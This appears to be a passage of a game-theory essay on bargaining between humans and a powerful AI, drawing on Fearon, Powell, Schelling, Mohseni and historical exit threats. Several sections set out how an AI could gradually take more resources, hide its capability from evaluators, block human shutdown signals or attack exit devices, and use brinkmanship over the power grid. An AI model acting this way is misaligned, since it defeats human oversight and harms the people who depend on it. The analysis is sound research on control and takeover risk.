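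If such a group went on strike on everyone's behalf, its threat could be much stronger than a general strike by people the AI can replace. But its members would have to give up a comfortable income. In the running example, the AI could pay up to 110 points to a group that controlled everything the AI needed before it would prefer to manage alone. Even half of that, shared among 5 percent of the population, would make each member about eleven times as well off as the average person under the original bargain.

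## What does it do to the threat when dependence grows in stages?

So far, the payoffs in the running example have mostly stayed the same from year to year. In practice, people would probably hand work over to the AI a piece at a time, and each handover would change what the two sides produce together and what each could do alone. Suppose humans run the power plants and chip factories in stage 1, as before. The AI takes over the power plants in stage 2 and most of the work in the chip factories in stage 3. Output rises each time because the AI does the work better. The human exit payoff falls because fewer people still know how to do that work, and the AI's exit payoff rises.

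| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 200 | 230 | 260 |
| Human exit payoff | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| AI exit payoff | 90 | 110 | 140 |
| Human share if the AI splits everything evenly, as promised | 100 | 115 | 130 |
| Human share under the outside option principle | 100 | 115 | 120 |
| Human share under Nash's solution, with exit as the fallback | 70 | 67.5 | 62.5 |
| Human share if the AI makes all the offers | 30 | 15 | 5 |

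If the AI keeps its promise, humans gain 15 points at every step, so refusing would look foolish. This is staged dependence, in which each step is attractive by itself but the steps together make leaving ruinous. By stage 3, humans who left would fall from 130 points to 5. The AI's independence has by then risen from 45 to 54 percent. Above 50 percent, humans can't defend an even split by threatening to leave.

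The last three rows show what humans can expect if the two sides renegotiate at each stage. Under Nash's solution, humans lose at both steps, although output grows by 30 each time. They get less whenever output grows by less than the fall in their exit payoff plus the rise in the AI's. That sum is 35 at the first step and 40 at the second. Under the outside option principle, humans still gain. The AI could get more by leaving than from an even split only in stage 3, so it then gets the 140 it could have alone, which leaves humans 120.

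As in the original dispute, the choice between these forecasts depends largely on what each side lives on while they argue. If humans stopped work, they would live on 15 points in stage 2 and 5 in stage 3, while the AI would live on 110 and then 140. The outside option forecast assumes that delay hurts both sides equally, so at each stage it becomes less plausible and Nash's forecast becomes more plausible. The last row applies if the AI can change the terms without asking.

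The timing of negotiations also matters. Before stage 2, if humans refuse to hand over the power plants, both sides keep what they have. If each has 100, Nash's solution splits the 30 new points evenly and humans get 115. After the handover, humans' fallback is 15 and the AI's is 110, so the same rule gives humans 67.5. An agreement made before the handover protects humans only if the AI can't reopen it afterwards.

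### Slices too small to fight over

In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling describes a child whose parents forbid it to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with its feet in the water, then stands up, then wades a little, and soon the parents are telling it not to swim out of sight. Schelling calls this salami tactics. It works because most commitments are vague in detail, and no country starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border. If there is no sharp line between a trivial violation and a serious one, a party can start with a violation too small to provoke a response and go further in small steps. The tactic can fail, as it did for the Soviet Union in Cuba.

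*Salami Tactics* (2021) models a state that takes something small and a rival that must accept the loss or retaliate. The rival accepts if it expects retaliation to hurt it more than losing the present and future influence that retaliation would save. The tactic suits a state best when retaliation would hurt the rival badly, the loss is hard to reverse, the state loses little by taking, the rival has little fear of further losses, and more gains are possible. The paper cites Dan Altman's finding that, since the First World War, states have been roughly nine times more likely to gain territory by simply taking it than by threatening.

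An AI that kept a little more computing power each year could meet all five conditions. Humans might hope to use the one about fear of further losses, because a rival who expects to lose much more has a stronger reason to act early. But foresight doesn't help them in the running example. If the AI starts stage 3 from an even split and takes 5 more points every year, it needs 25 years to bring humans from 130 points down to 5. In every year before the last, humans get more by staying than by leaving, so they stay even if they foresee all the losses.

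An AI that was sure of this could take everything at once. It would have reason to go slowly if it didn't know the least people would accept, or if a sudden loss might provoke them into doing something other than leaving. The handovers weaken the threat more than going slowly does. In stage 1, humans would leave rather than accept 25 points, but in stage 3 they would accept 25, or even 6. They would then tolerate a breach that would once have ended cooperation, and the AI would not have had to break any promise to bring this about.

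### Bargaining over future bargaining power

In most bargaining models, what the parties divide today is assumed to have no effect on how strong they will be tomorrow. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1996), drops this assumption. In his model, one state announces a division of territory in each period, and a second state accepts it or goes to war. A war eliminates one of them. Each state's odds of winning depend on how much territory it held in the previous period, so a state that gives up land today fights from a weaker position later.

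One might expect the second state to fight at once rather than start down this road. Fearon proves that it won't, provided that small changes in territory make only small changes in the odds of winning. The first state can then always find a demand that the second is just willing to accept. If a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, the first state takes an additional share of

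c(1 − δ)²

in each period, where δ is the discount factor and c is the second state's cost of war. (A cost of 1 equals the value of holding all the territory for one period.) With a cost of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the first state takes 1 percent of the territory per period until the second has nothing left. If war costs twice as much, it takes 2 percent.

Foresight slows this process. If territory had no effect on military strength, the first state would take 10 percent immediately and then stop. Because territory does affect strength, the second state resists harder. It takes ten periods to lose the same 10 percent, but it keeps losing territory after that.

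Concessions need not end in elimination. If the odds of winning a war respond strongly to changes in territory, the state that starts out weaker loses everything or nearly everything. If they respond weakly, the concessions lead to a stable division, because a state that gives up land loses strength more slowly than it loses land, and fighting becomes more attractive compared with what it has left.

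By analogy with two states dividing land, human bargaining power could stabilize if later handovers weakened it less than earlier ones. In the running example, later handovers weaken it more. The AI's exit payoff exceeds the humans' by 60 points in stage 1, 95 in stage 2 and 135 in stage 3. The analogy is loose because the amount of land is fixed, while handing work to the AI creates new output that could compensate humans for their weaker position.

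### When a shift in power is too large

Fearon's states can go to war if power shifts suddenly. Suppose that whoever crosses a certain river gains a large military advantage. The second state may then fight rather than give up the riverbank, because the first can't promise not to use its new advantage to demand more. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the same mechanism explains several other kinds of war. Let M₁ and M₂ be what the rising and the declining party could each secure, now and in the future, by using force. Let B be the value of everything there is to divide. Bargaining must break down if

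δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

The left side measures how much stronger the rising party becomes by waiting one period, and the right side is what the two parties save by not fighting. The rising party can offer its opponent everything they have today, but it can't credibly promise to accept less in the future than it could then take by force. If today's offer plus what the declining party can expect later is worth less to it than a war now, it fights. Powell also limits Fearon's result about rivers, in which a jump of any size can lead to war if the states are patient enough. If war destroys a fixed fraction d of everything, the chance of winning has to jump by at least d/(1 − d) to make war certain, which is 25 percentage points if war destroys a fifth.

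We can apply this condition to humans and the AI by replacing war with exit. Suppose that stage 2 begins next year and lasts, and that the discount factor is 0.9. Over all future years, leaving now is worth 300 points to humans and 900 to the AI, while continued cooperation gives them 2,270 to divide. If the AI waits until next year, leaving will be worth 1,100 to it, or 990 in today's terms. Power therefore shifts toward the AI by 90 points, but the two sides gain 1,070 by staying together, so humans have no reason to leave in advance. They would do so only if the AI's annual exit payoff jumped in a single year from 90 points to about 219 of the 230 available. Unlike a declining state, which may attack before it is too late, people who depend on the AI would lose too much by leaving.

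Humans would lose much less by refusing the next handover. If refusing let them keep an even split of 200 points forever, that would be worth 1,000 to them. A jump in the AI's exit payoff to a little over 141 would then be enough to make them refuse any offer. In stage 2 that payoff is only 110, so the AI could credibly promise terms that would leave humans better off than refusing. Powell's condition doesn't establish whether humans would get such terms.

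Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this theory to AIs roughly as powerful as humanity. He thinks a vastly stronger system would have too little to lose for such models to be useful. He gives three reasons to expect power to shift toward AI: performance improves predictably with more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, and AI systems may speed up their own improvement. The last two could produce jumps like the one at Fearon's river. Humanity therefore can't trust an AI to stick to today's bargain.

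Goldstein also points out that some bargains themselves shift power. An AI might want the right to improve itself, and humans might want an off switch. Even a limited right to self-improvement makes the AI stronger in the next negotiation, so there is no obvious compromise. Handing over the power plants has the same effect, although it looks like an ordinary business decision. Goldstein does find one reason for hope in the study of rising powers, which is that a state that trades profitably with its rival may have less reason to renegotiate.

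### Stopping a transition that could benefit both sides

Mohseni models the choice to refuse in two periods. After the first, humans can keep the existing agreement by halting the move to a more capable and more independent AI. If they let the move go ahead, the two sides make a new agreement that reflects the AI's stronger position. Humans halt the move if the new agreement would give them less than the old one.

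Suppose the two sides reopen the terms at each stage and divide the gains by Nash's rule. Humans then stop in stage 1, because they have 70 points there and would have 62.5 in stage 3. Both sides lose by stopping. Stage 3 produces 260 points, so a division that gave humans 80 and the AI 180 would be better for both than the 70 and 130 they get in stage 1. But once the AI had the factories, it could reopen the terms and get 197.5.

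If the AI could commit in advance to how the gains from cooperation would later be divided, humans would stop only when stopping gave up no further gains. The commitment would have to hold even if the AI could later outthink whoever enforced it. The two sides would also have to bargain over its terms, so humans would get better terms while the AI still needed them.

Humans would not need such a device if the AI cared enough about them, but a moderate amount of care can make the problem worse. In an example Mohseni computes, a moderately aligned AI gives humans a better first agreement, so they have more to lose by going on. They halt in more cases than they would with an AI that did not care at all. The wasteful halting disappears only when alignment is close to perfect.

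To halt in time, humans must also know how capable the AI is. If they would stop any AI that they knew to be highly capable, such an AI has a reason to appear weaker. Mohseni finds that all highly capable AIs hide their capability if doing so costs them less than

(1 − η)V,

where V is the value to the AI of continuing and η (eta) is the chance that evaluators detect the concealment. Going from stage 1 to stage 3 under Nash's solution raises the AI's payoff from 130 to 197.5, a gain of 67.5. If hiding its capability costs it 20, it will hide unless evaluators have at least a 70 percent chance of catching it.

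The result assumes that highly capable AIs are not too common. If they were, humans might halt even an AI that looked weak. The result also assumes that capability and alignment are unrelated. An AI that cares about humans may then hide its capability for the same reason as one that doesn't, so catching an AI hiding its capability reveals nothing about its goals. Mohseni notes that people can already make language models deliberately underperform on capability tests.

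### Who decides how dependent humans become?

In Mohseni's two-period model, humanity decides as one party whether to take the next step. In reality, many firms, public agencies and households each decide how much work to give to AI, and nobody decides the total. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose its influence this way without any AI planning it.

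Firms that keep strict human oversight could lose business to firms that let AI make decisions faster. AI workers can be copied, don't tire, and aren't covered by the wage and safety rules that apply to human workers. Firms and workers also have less reason to invest in skills they expect AI to take over. The human exit payoff can therefore start to fall before the AI has taken over any of the work.

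A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to give its citizens a say than one funded by taxes on their work. Companies that profit from replacing workers can also spend some of those profits on influencing policy and public opinion, which could make it harder for people to use the state to protect their place in the economy. Kulveit and colleagues think that this could go on for a long time while people became richer and the economy appeared to thrive. This would match the even-split row in the table, where people's income rises as their ability to leave disappears.

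The argument is a forecast that history only partly supports. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that labor's share of US output has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century, through many waves of automation. They expect AI to be different because it may replace people at nearly every kind of mental work, whereas earlier machines left people more complex tasks to move into.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) uses a formal model to show how firms can end up automating more than is good for them. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving. The worker then has less to spend, which reduces sales across the industry, but the firm bears only its own share of that loss. In the paper's illustrative figures, replacing a worker saves 70 percent of the wage and costs the industry 35 percent of the wage in sales. If there are ten firms, the one replacing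 the worker loses only 3.5 percent of the wage in sales, and together the firms automate almost twice as much as would be best for their combined profits.

Every firm in the model foresees this outcome, but automating is still its best choice whatever the others do, so a voluntary agreement to hold back would not last. More competition and more productive AI both make the problem worse. The basic model makes strong assumptions, such as that firm owners spend nothing on the industry's products, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that relaxing several of them does not remove the excess automation.

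Human bargaining power could disappear in the same way. Suppose again that humanity consists of ten equal groups. A group that hands its work to the AI gains 2 points, but this weakens humanity's position, and the ten groups lose 2.75 points in total, split evenly. The group bears only 0.275 of that loss, so it hands over its work whatever the others do. Once all ten have done this, they have gained 20 points and lost 27.5, and the total human share has fallen from 70 to 62.5. Each group would have preferred that none of them did it. Humanity can halt as Mohseni describes only if someone can stop all ten groups, and any plan to pace AI development also requires this.

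### Does the AI become more dependent too?

Cooperation could also make the AI need humans more. In *The Game Theory of Cooperation*, dnhkng argues that this would happen while a superintelligence still relied on humans to supply its chips. The longer the two sides worked together, the more the AI would have invested in shared infrastructure and the more know-how it would lose by breaking off. By dnhkng's estimates, an AI that cooperated would have a thousand times as much computing over fifty years as one that defected.

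In the running example, cooperation becomes more valuable. The two sides together produce 80 points more than they would apart in stage 1, and 115 more in stage 3. Under Nash's solution, the AI would lose 40 points if cooperation ended in stage 1 and 57.5 if it ended in stage 3. The human share still falls, because humans become worse off alone and the AI becomes better off alone.

Growing dependence by the AI would help humans if it lowered the AI's exit payoff. Suppose the AI let its own abilities lapse, as humans do, and its exit payoff fell from 90 in stage 1 to 80 in stage 2 and 60 in stage 3. Nash's solution would give humans 70, 82.5 and 102.5 points in those stages. If the two sides split everything evenly in stage 3, the AI would lose 70 points from exit. A breach that gained it 20 points if humans stayed would then lose it points on average if it put the chance of human exit above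 about 22 percent. In the original example, that threshold was two in three. But the floor under the human share would still be only 5 points.

Whether the AI's exit payoff would fall depends on what it learns from working with people. dnhkng says that by defecting, the AI would lose the unwritten knowledge that engineers pass on to it, among other things. But the AI would keep what it had already learned, and so would need the engineers less. Its dependence would grow only if it came to rely on new human contributions faster than it learned to replace the old ones. An AI acting as one party could also keep spare capacity in case humans left, while competing human firms have little reason to pay for a reserve that benefits everyone.

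dnhkng's comparison also leaves out small breaches. It sets full cooperation against an open break that disrupts the supply of chips, but an AI that kept the factories running and took a few more points each year would avoid most of that disruption. And dnhkng accepts that different dynamics apply once the AI has its own infrastructure. People who expected the AI to turn on them at that point would have reason to refuse the handovers that led there.

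Mohseni points to biology for evidence that very unequal partners can stay together as long as the stronger one still needs what the weaker one does. Mitochondria have survived inside other cells even though most of their genes have moved to the host's nucleus. But the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after it acquired another way to do the mitochondrion's essential work.

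## Can commitment, reputation or risk make a self-harming threat believable?

Once the AI has broken the bargain, humans would rather stay and get 80 points than leave and get 30. Reparations would give them a reason to hold out, but only while the AI expects to pay. Bargainers with a similar problem have tried giving up the choice in advance, leaving it partly to chance, taking the losses from a fight a little at a time, and fighting one dispute to influence later ones.

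### Giving up the choice in advance

If humans could not back out of a threat to leave, the threat would make the AI keep the bargain. A commitment device is an arrangement that makes backing out of a threat hard or impossible. Slantchev calculates what such a device could be worth in a crisis between two states. A state gains 1 if it alone escalates and loses 1 if only the other does, and each loses 5 if both escalate. When both keep their options open and neither can predict the other, each loses 0.2 on average. A state that first makes its own retreat impossible gains 1, because the other then loses less by backing down than by escalating.

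A device that carries out a threat automatically works only if the other side knows about it and believes that nobody can undo it. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will poison the atmosphere after any nuclear explosion on its soil, but hasn't told the Americans, so the machine can't deter them. Milder devices are common in trade policy, where many countries automatically raise tariffs if another country subsidizes its exports. Power companies could install equipment that cuts off the AI's data centers when meters show it using more than its share.

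Letting the AI inspect such equipment might also show it how to disable the equipment or falsify the readings. But a device that the AI can't see clearly may not deter it. In *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996) study a monopolist that might be able to bind itself to fight newcomers. The newcomers think this fairly unlikely, and they learn of the monopolist's plan through a signal that is occasionally wrong. If they expect no commitment to fight, they dismiss any signal of one as an error and enter anyway. A monopolist that had bound itself would then have to fight newcomers it had failed to deter. Adolph and Wolfstetter prove that newcomers always enter and the monopolist never fights, even if errors are very rare. The proof assumes that the monopolist can't choose its commitment at random. Without that assumption, commitment might keep some of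 its value.

Humans could instead give the decision to people who would really leave. According to Slantchev, France considered letting its military control nuclear weapons, since officers might use them more promptly than a civilian government. Similarly, humans could let a community that lives without the AI's services control part of the power grid. After a breach, the AI would lose 30 points a year from exit, so it would pay nearly that much to stop this community from acting. Shared among a few thousand people, that would be an enormous income. The AI could also try to persuade them. People who cared little for money and rarely dealt with the AI would be the hardest to win over, but everyone else might hesitate to give them so much power.

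A promise to a third party can also bind. *Schelling on bargaining*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a seller who would accept 6,000 for a car and a buyer who would pay up to 10,000. The seller promises to pay someone else 5,000 if the car sells for less than 10,000, so the buyer has to pay 10,000. Humans could likewise pledge to forfeit something if they stayed after a breach. At a discount factor of 0.9, leaving for good gives them 500 points less than staying, so the forfeit would have to be worth more than that. But the recipient would get nothing if humans left, so it would gain by releasing them from the pledge for a smaller sum. If all of humanity made the pledge, it would also be hard to find anyone outside the dispute to hold it.

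A law that is slow to repeal binds people for a limited time. Suppose that humans must leave after a breach, can't return for n years, and then accept the breach after all. The AI loses 10 points a year while they are away and gains 20 a year afterwards. It keeps the bargain only if

δⁿ < 1/3,

where δ is its discount factor. The law would have to hold for 11 years at a discount factor of 0.9 and for 110 years at 0.99. If the AI lost a fifth of its output every year until humans returned, and then recovered at once, five years would be enough at 0.9. Even five years is a long time for a legislature to keep people on 30 points when it could vote to give them 80, and the AI could campaign for repeal throughout.

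### Leaving exit partly to chance

When humans can't credibly threaten to leave, they may still be able to threaten a risk of leaving. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) called this a threat that leaves something to chance. Slantchev illustrates it with a chess game in which both players pay a heavy fine if one has moved a knight across the middle of the board and the other has moved a queen across it. Neither player will make the move that triggers a certain fine, but if a referee rolls a die and imposes the fine only on a six, a player may make that move and wait for the other to retreat.

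A two-in-three chance of exit is enough to deter the AI, because it lowers the AI's average payoff from a breach to 100. If the AI's exit payoff is E instead of 90, the chance must be at least 20/(120 − E). The required chance reaches 1 when E is 100, and if E is any higher, even certain exit would not deter the AI.

After a breach, a two-in-three chance of exit would leave humans with 47 points on average, so they would still prefer to stay and get 80. A smaller risk that they can repeat works better. Suppose that humans run a risk r of leaving for good in each year the breach lasts, and that both sides have a discount factor of 0.9. Giving in now is worth 1,000 points to the AI over all future years. Holding out for one more year is worth 1,020 if humans stay and 900 if they leave. The AI does better to give in if r is more than 1/6, or about 17 percent.

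Accepting the breach is worth 800 points to humans. If they run the risk for a year and the AI then gives in, they get 980 with luck and 300 without it. They prefer this to accepting the breach if

980(1 − r) + 300r ≥ 800,

which holds for any r up to about 26 percent. A risk between 17 and 26 percent is therefore large enough to move the AI and small enough for humans to accept. This range disappears as the AI becomes more independent. With an exit payoff of 95, the AI would give in only at a risk of 29 percent or more. Slantchev finds a similarly narrow range in an example where a defender doesn't know how tough a challenger is. Threatening a risk of war instead of certain war helps only if the chance of a tough challenger is between 80 and 83 percent.

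Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, prove a more general result about threats that would hurt both sides. A threatener who can only start a war or keep the peace gets nothing, but one who can take a visible action that starts a war with some probability can extract nearly everything the victim would lose in a war. The risk must be small enough that the threatener prefers it to losing all future payments. The victim pays because it expects the threatener to run the risk whenever payment stops, and the threatener would run it because the victim would otherwise never pay again. The model can also produce the opposite outcome, in which the victim expects no punishment and pays nothing, and the threatener then has no reason to punish.

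Schwarz and Sonin's historical example is the French diplomat d'Eon, who held secret letters about Louis XV's preparations to invade Britain. D'Eon's threat to publish them seemed empty, because publication could have made d'Eon a despised traitor in both countries. D'Eon then published a pamphlet with hints and small extracts, any of which might have led the British to the rest. In response, the French crown granted d'Eon an allowance and permission to stay in England. An AI could use the same method against humans, for example by letting the power grid run with slightly too little reserve power.

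The risk has to come from something that nobody fully controls, because officials who roll a die to decide whether to carry out the threat can ignore the result. After a breach, angry people might strike, sabotage data centers or elect leaders who promise to stop cooperating. McDermott similarly argues that emotion can introduce chance into nuclear crises, although leaders still choose whether to escalate. Scholars disagree about how often events escape control. According to RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-5*, Trachtenberg objected that the theory of accidental war rests largely on one interpretation of the crisis of July 1914. A superintelligence that could predict or calm public anger would face less risk than humans believed they were creating.

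### Paying for exit in installments

Dividing a cost into steps can make a threat believable even if carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off. *A New Theory Concerning the Credibility and Success of Threats to Sue* (Bebchuk, 1996) showed this for lawsuits that cost the plaintiff more than they can win. Grundfest and Huang (2006) work through Bebchuk's example, in which a plaintiff expects to win 100 and the case would cost each side 140. If the plaintiff had to pay the 140 all at once, the defendant could ignore the threat to sue.

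Now suppose each side pays in two steps of 70. Once the plaintiff has paid the first 70, paying another 70 brings in 100, so the plaintiff would go on. At that point the plaintiff would settle for anything above 30, and the defendant would pay anything below 170. With equal bargaining power, they settle for 100. The first step is therefore worthwhile too, because the plaintiff pays 70 to reach a settlement of 100. The defendant foresees this and settles for 100 before either side has spent anything.

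Schwartz and Wickelgren (2007), in *Advantage Defendant*, object that the result depends on how the parties bargain. Halfway through the case, the defendant can answer every demand with an offer of 30. The plaintiff can't do better by going on, so the defendant has no reason to offer more. But a plaintiff who expects to get only 30 won't pay the first 70, so the threat to sue is empty again. This is the outside option principle applied to lawsuits. Grundfest and Huang show that new information can also undermine the threat. Suppose both sides will learn halfway through whether the claim is worth 130 or 70, with equal chances. The plaintiff would settle for 130 in the good case and give up in the bad one, for an average of 65, which is less than the first payment of 70.

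It is worth the plaintiff's while to spend the last 70 because a court will then make the defendant pay, but humans who complete a gradual exit get only what they can produce without the AI. They could pay some of the cost of leaving in advance, much as a plaintiff in Rasmusen's model pays a lawyer a nonrefundable fee. If they had already retrained workers, replaced lost equipment and separated their networks from the AI's, they might get 45 points a year after leaving instead of the equivalent of 30. This would raise the minimum share they would accept, but they would still prefer the 80 they get by putting up with the breach. They would therefore stop before the last step, and an AI that foresaw this could ignore the earlier ones. Gradual withdrawal would be more credible if the last step gave humans something worth more than that 80, such as physical control of the data centers.

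Humans could also withhold only some of what they supply. If they withheld a tenth, and each side lost a tenth of what it would lose from full exit, humans would get 75 and the AI 117, which is still more than the 100 the AI gets from the bargain. To bring the AI down to 100, humans would have to withhold two thirds and get only 47 themselves. Slantchev explains that limited retaliation works mainly through the losses still to come, because an opponent gives in to save what it has left. The AI therefore has to believe that humans will withhold more, even though this would leave them worse off than accepting the breach.

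### Leaving now to be believed later

Carrying out a self-harming threat could be worthwhile if it made the AI expect humans to carry out later ones. In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten (1974) found that game theory seems to rule this out. A chain store faces a possible competitor in each of a series of towns. In the last town there are no later competitors to deter, so the store shares the market there. By backward induction, it also shares the market in every earlier town, even though one would expect it to fight the first few competitors to deter the rest.

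Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, add the assumption that competitors see a slight chance that the store is a tough type that gains from fighting. A store that gives in once reveals that it is an ordinary type, and competitors then enter everywhere. An ordinary store therefore fights early on so that competitors still think it might be tough. A one-in-a-thousand chance of toughness can deter every competitor while more than ten towns remain. The result is the same if a single rival keeps trying to enter, which is closer to the dispute with the AI.

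Humans would need a longer future than the chain store. They lose 50 points by leaving for a year and gain 20 in every later year that the AI keeps the bargain, so they need three such years to recover the loss. Suppose that the AI decides every year whether to breach, and humans decide whether to leave for that year. If we apply Kreps and Wilson's argument to these payoffs and ignore discounting, then with up to three decisions left, the AI keeps the bargain only if it thinks the chance that humans are the tough type is at least two thirds. For every three further decisions, the required chance falls by a third. It is about 20 percent with ten decisions left, and falls to one in a thousand only when 52 remain.

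The bargain has no fixed end, but the threat stops working once the AI's exit payoff reaches 100. If both sides expect that to happen in ten years, humans have ten yearly decisions in which to use a reputation. Deciding monthly would give them 120, and with proportionally smaller stakes, a one-in-a-thousand doubt would deter the AI for more than five years. But leaving for a month would probably do humans far more than a twelfth of the harm of leaving for a year, because the damage from disconnecting comes at the start.

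Slantchev points out that a reputation must also carry over from one dispute to the next. The AI may learn little about a new government from its predecessor's stand, particularly if voters removed that predecessor because of the hardship. Having several AIs would help, since a stand against one could deter the others. Milgrom (1982) similarly finds that having many potential entrants is central to making a costly fight rational.

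An AI that could predict human decisions perfectly would have no uncertainty about them for humans to exploit. Reputation might still matter if humans weren't sure how much the AI knew. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with the point that a store may fight even if every competitor knows it is weak, as long as its weakness is not common knowledge.

The AI can build a reputation too. In Kreps and Wilson's model, when each side is unsure about the other, both may keep fighting in the hope that the other gives up first. In such a contest, humans would sacrifice 50 points a year to win back 20, while the AI would sacrifice only 10 to gain the same 20, so it could hold out much longer.

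### If the AI commits first

The side that commits first has the advantage. If the AI had already put the extra computing power into a project it couldn't interrupt, and humans then made their exit automatic, they would trigger the exit without changing what the AI does. An AI that could alter its own software might bind itself in seconds, while humans would need months to pass a law. But humans can commit before the AI exists, or before it is strong enough to interfere.

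Racing to commit is dangerous because both sides may end up committed. Slantchev describes how Russia and Germany mobilized in the summer of 1914 under plans they could hardly stop once begun. Russia feared that Germany would exploit a partial mobilization, and Germany feared an attack by France. He recommends leaving the opponent a way to back down. An exit device could, for instance, give the AI a few days to return the computing power before the electricity went off, but the AI could also use that time to attack the device.

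### False alarms

A device that nobody can stop also acts on mistakes. Suppose it deters the AI completely, so that humans get 100 points instead of 80, but has some chance each year of causing a permanent exit by accident. At a discount factor of 0.9, humans are better off with the device only if that chance is below about 3.8 percent. At 0.99, the limit is 0.4 percent, or one accident in 250 years. A more sensitive device would make more mistakes, and a less sensitive one would let the AI take a little extra every year without setting it off.

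The designers must also decide what happens if communication fails. In a Cold War crisis, American bombers were to fly to holding points outside Soviet territory and turn back unless they received an explicit order to attack. If the AI's electricity stayed on until humans sent a signal to cut it, the AI could block the signal to keep humans from withdrawing. If the electricity went off unless humans kept renewing it, a storm or a software fault could end cooperation.

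### Is it right to bind people to a ruinous act?

The strongest moral argument for the device is that, if it works, humans keep 100 points instead of 80 and nobody has to leave. If it fails to deter the AI, it forces people into an exit that most of them would by then want to stop. Patients who depended on the AI's medicines could die because of a decision other people made, perhaps before those patients were born.

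How far a commitment device can be justified depends on how much the AI would otherwise take. It is hard to defend risking many lives to recover a fifth of what humans get from the bargain. The case is stronger if the AI would take nearly everything, but then people would leave by choice, because they would have more on their own. Schram similarly notes in *Conflicts that leave something to chance* that no state would deliberately launch a suicidal nuclear strike unless it faced a threat to its existence. A commitment device is therefore useful only when people would be better off accepting the AI's breach than leaving, and those are the cases in which forcing them to leave harms them most compared with giving in.

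Leaving exit to chance reduces the expected harm, since a 17 percent risk of having to leave is much less bad than a certainty. But if people did have to leave, the harm to them would be just as great. A vote beforehand would give the device some legitimacy, though people born later could not take part, and a majority that could manage without the AI might vote to endanger a minority that couldn't.

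## How have exit threats by weaker parties fared?

Weaker parties have often refused to deal with stronger ones in the hope of better terms. Their experience gives some evidence about how much hardship people will bear to keep a refusal going and when the stronger side gives in, both of which are assumptions in the running example.

### The American embargo of 1807–09

In 1807 Britain and France were at war, and the British navy was stopping American merchant ships, seizing cargoes and forcing sailors into its service. France interfered with American shipping too, though less. As Irwin (2005) explains in *The Welfare Cost of Autarky*, the United States could submit, declare war or stop trading. President Thomas Jefferson chose to stop trading, and in December, at his request, Congress barred American ships from sailing to foreign ports and foreign ships from loading cargo in the United States.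 This kept American ships out of reach, and Jefferson hoped it would also cost Britain enough to change its policy.

The Americans carried out this threat. The tonnage of American ships entering British ports fell by 80 percent in 1808. Without foreign buyers, prices for American cotton, flour, tobacco and rice fell about 27 percent in half a year, and imported goods were about a third more expensive by the time the embargo ended. Irwin estimates that the embargo cost the United States about 5 percent of its gross national product, with a range of 4 to 6 percent. (Irwin's 2001 draft had put it at 8 percent.) Exports and shipping had been worth about 13 percent of GNP, but the loss was smaller because some trade continued and American workshops began to make goods that had been imported.

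The House of Representatives had approved the embargo by 82 votes to 45. Fourteen months later, members voted 82 to 33 against keeping it. In New England, where merchants lost heavily and people talked of secession, support fell from 19 members to one. Southern members split evenly, although the South grew the main export crops. Those crops did not spoil in storage, and the suspension of bankruptcy laws gave debtors some relief. By late 1808 more merchants were breaking the law, and in March 1809 Congress replaced the embargo with a narrower ban on trade with Britain and France, although neither country had changed its policy. Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury secretary, had warned in 1794 that an embargo might cause disorder and end in "a disgraceful retreat".

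*The 1807-1809 Embargo Against Great Britain* (Frankel, 1982) disputes that the embargo failed because it hurt the Americans more. The relative price of farm products that Britain had imported rose more there than the relative price of manufactured goods rose in the United States. A larger price rise doesn't prove a larger loss, which also depends on how much of each economy relied on the missing goods. But Britain could have been hurt more and still have refused to give in, because its government was weighing the loss of American trade against the loss of a weapon against France, and it cared more about the war. A later American ban on imports, in 1811, coincided with a downturn in Britain and apparently helped persuade the government to lift some of its restrictions.

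The embargo is not an encouraging precedent for humans in the running example. Americans gave up after a little over a year of losing about 5 percent. Humans who left after the AI's breach would lose 50 of their 80 points, or more than 60 percent. Americans might have held out longer if the embargo had been working, but humans would not know at first whether their exit was working.

### Greece in 2015

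The Greek government depended on loans from other euro countries and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which demanded spending cuts and reforms in return. Alexis Tsipras became prime minister in January 2015 after promising to undo those reforms and to get part of the country's €320 billion debt written off. His government's leverage was that Greece could default and leave the euro, which might damage the other members too.

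The same danger had helped Greece in 2010. According to Lim, Moutselos and McKenna (2018), in *Puzzled out?*, the German government wanted to avoid spending public money on Greece, but joined a €110 billion loan because it feared that a default would spread to banks and other countries. Greece had to accept harsh cuts and got no debt reduction, because it was the side that faced immediate collapse. Lim and colleagues conclude from the Greek bailouts of 2010, 2012 and 2015 that bargaining strength came mainly from being able to withstand a failure to agree. Greece owed the small concessions it won to outside experts who confirmed that its economy could not bear the strictest cuts, not to opposition from Greek voters.

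By 2015 the creditors had less to fear from a Greek exit. The euro area now had emergency funds that could lend to members in trouble. *Holding out for a better deal* (Pitsoulis and Schwuchow, 2015) reports that its governments felt much better prepared for an orderly Greek exit and that the crisis had not spread. Greece, meanwhile, could not find another lender. *Greece's 2015 Eurozone Bailout "Renegotiation"* (Zartaloudis, 2024) describes how Tsipras approached Russia, and how the government reportedly offered China favorable terms on the port of Piraeus and the railways if China bought Greek debt.

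Talks broke down on June 26, and Tsipras called a referendum on the creditors' terms. Four days later the existing loan program expired, and Greece missed a payment of about €1.6 billion to the IMF. The government closed the banks and limited withdrawals to €60 a day. On July 5 almost 62 percent of voters rejected the terms. On July 13, with the banks still closed, Tsipras accepted a deal that was in many ways harsher than the one voters had rejected.

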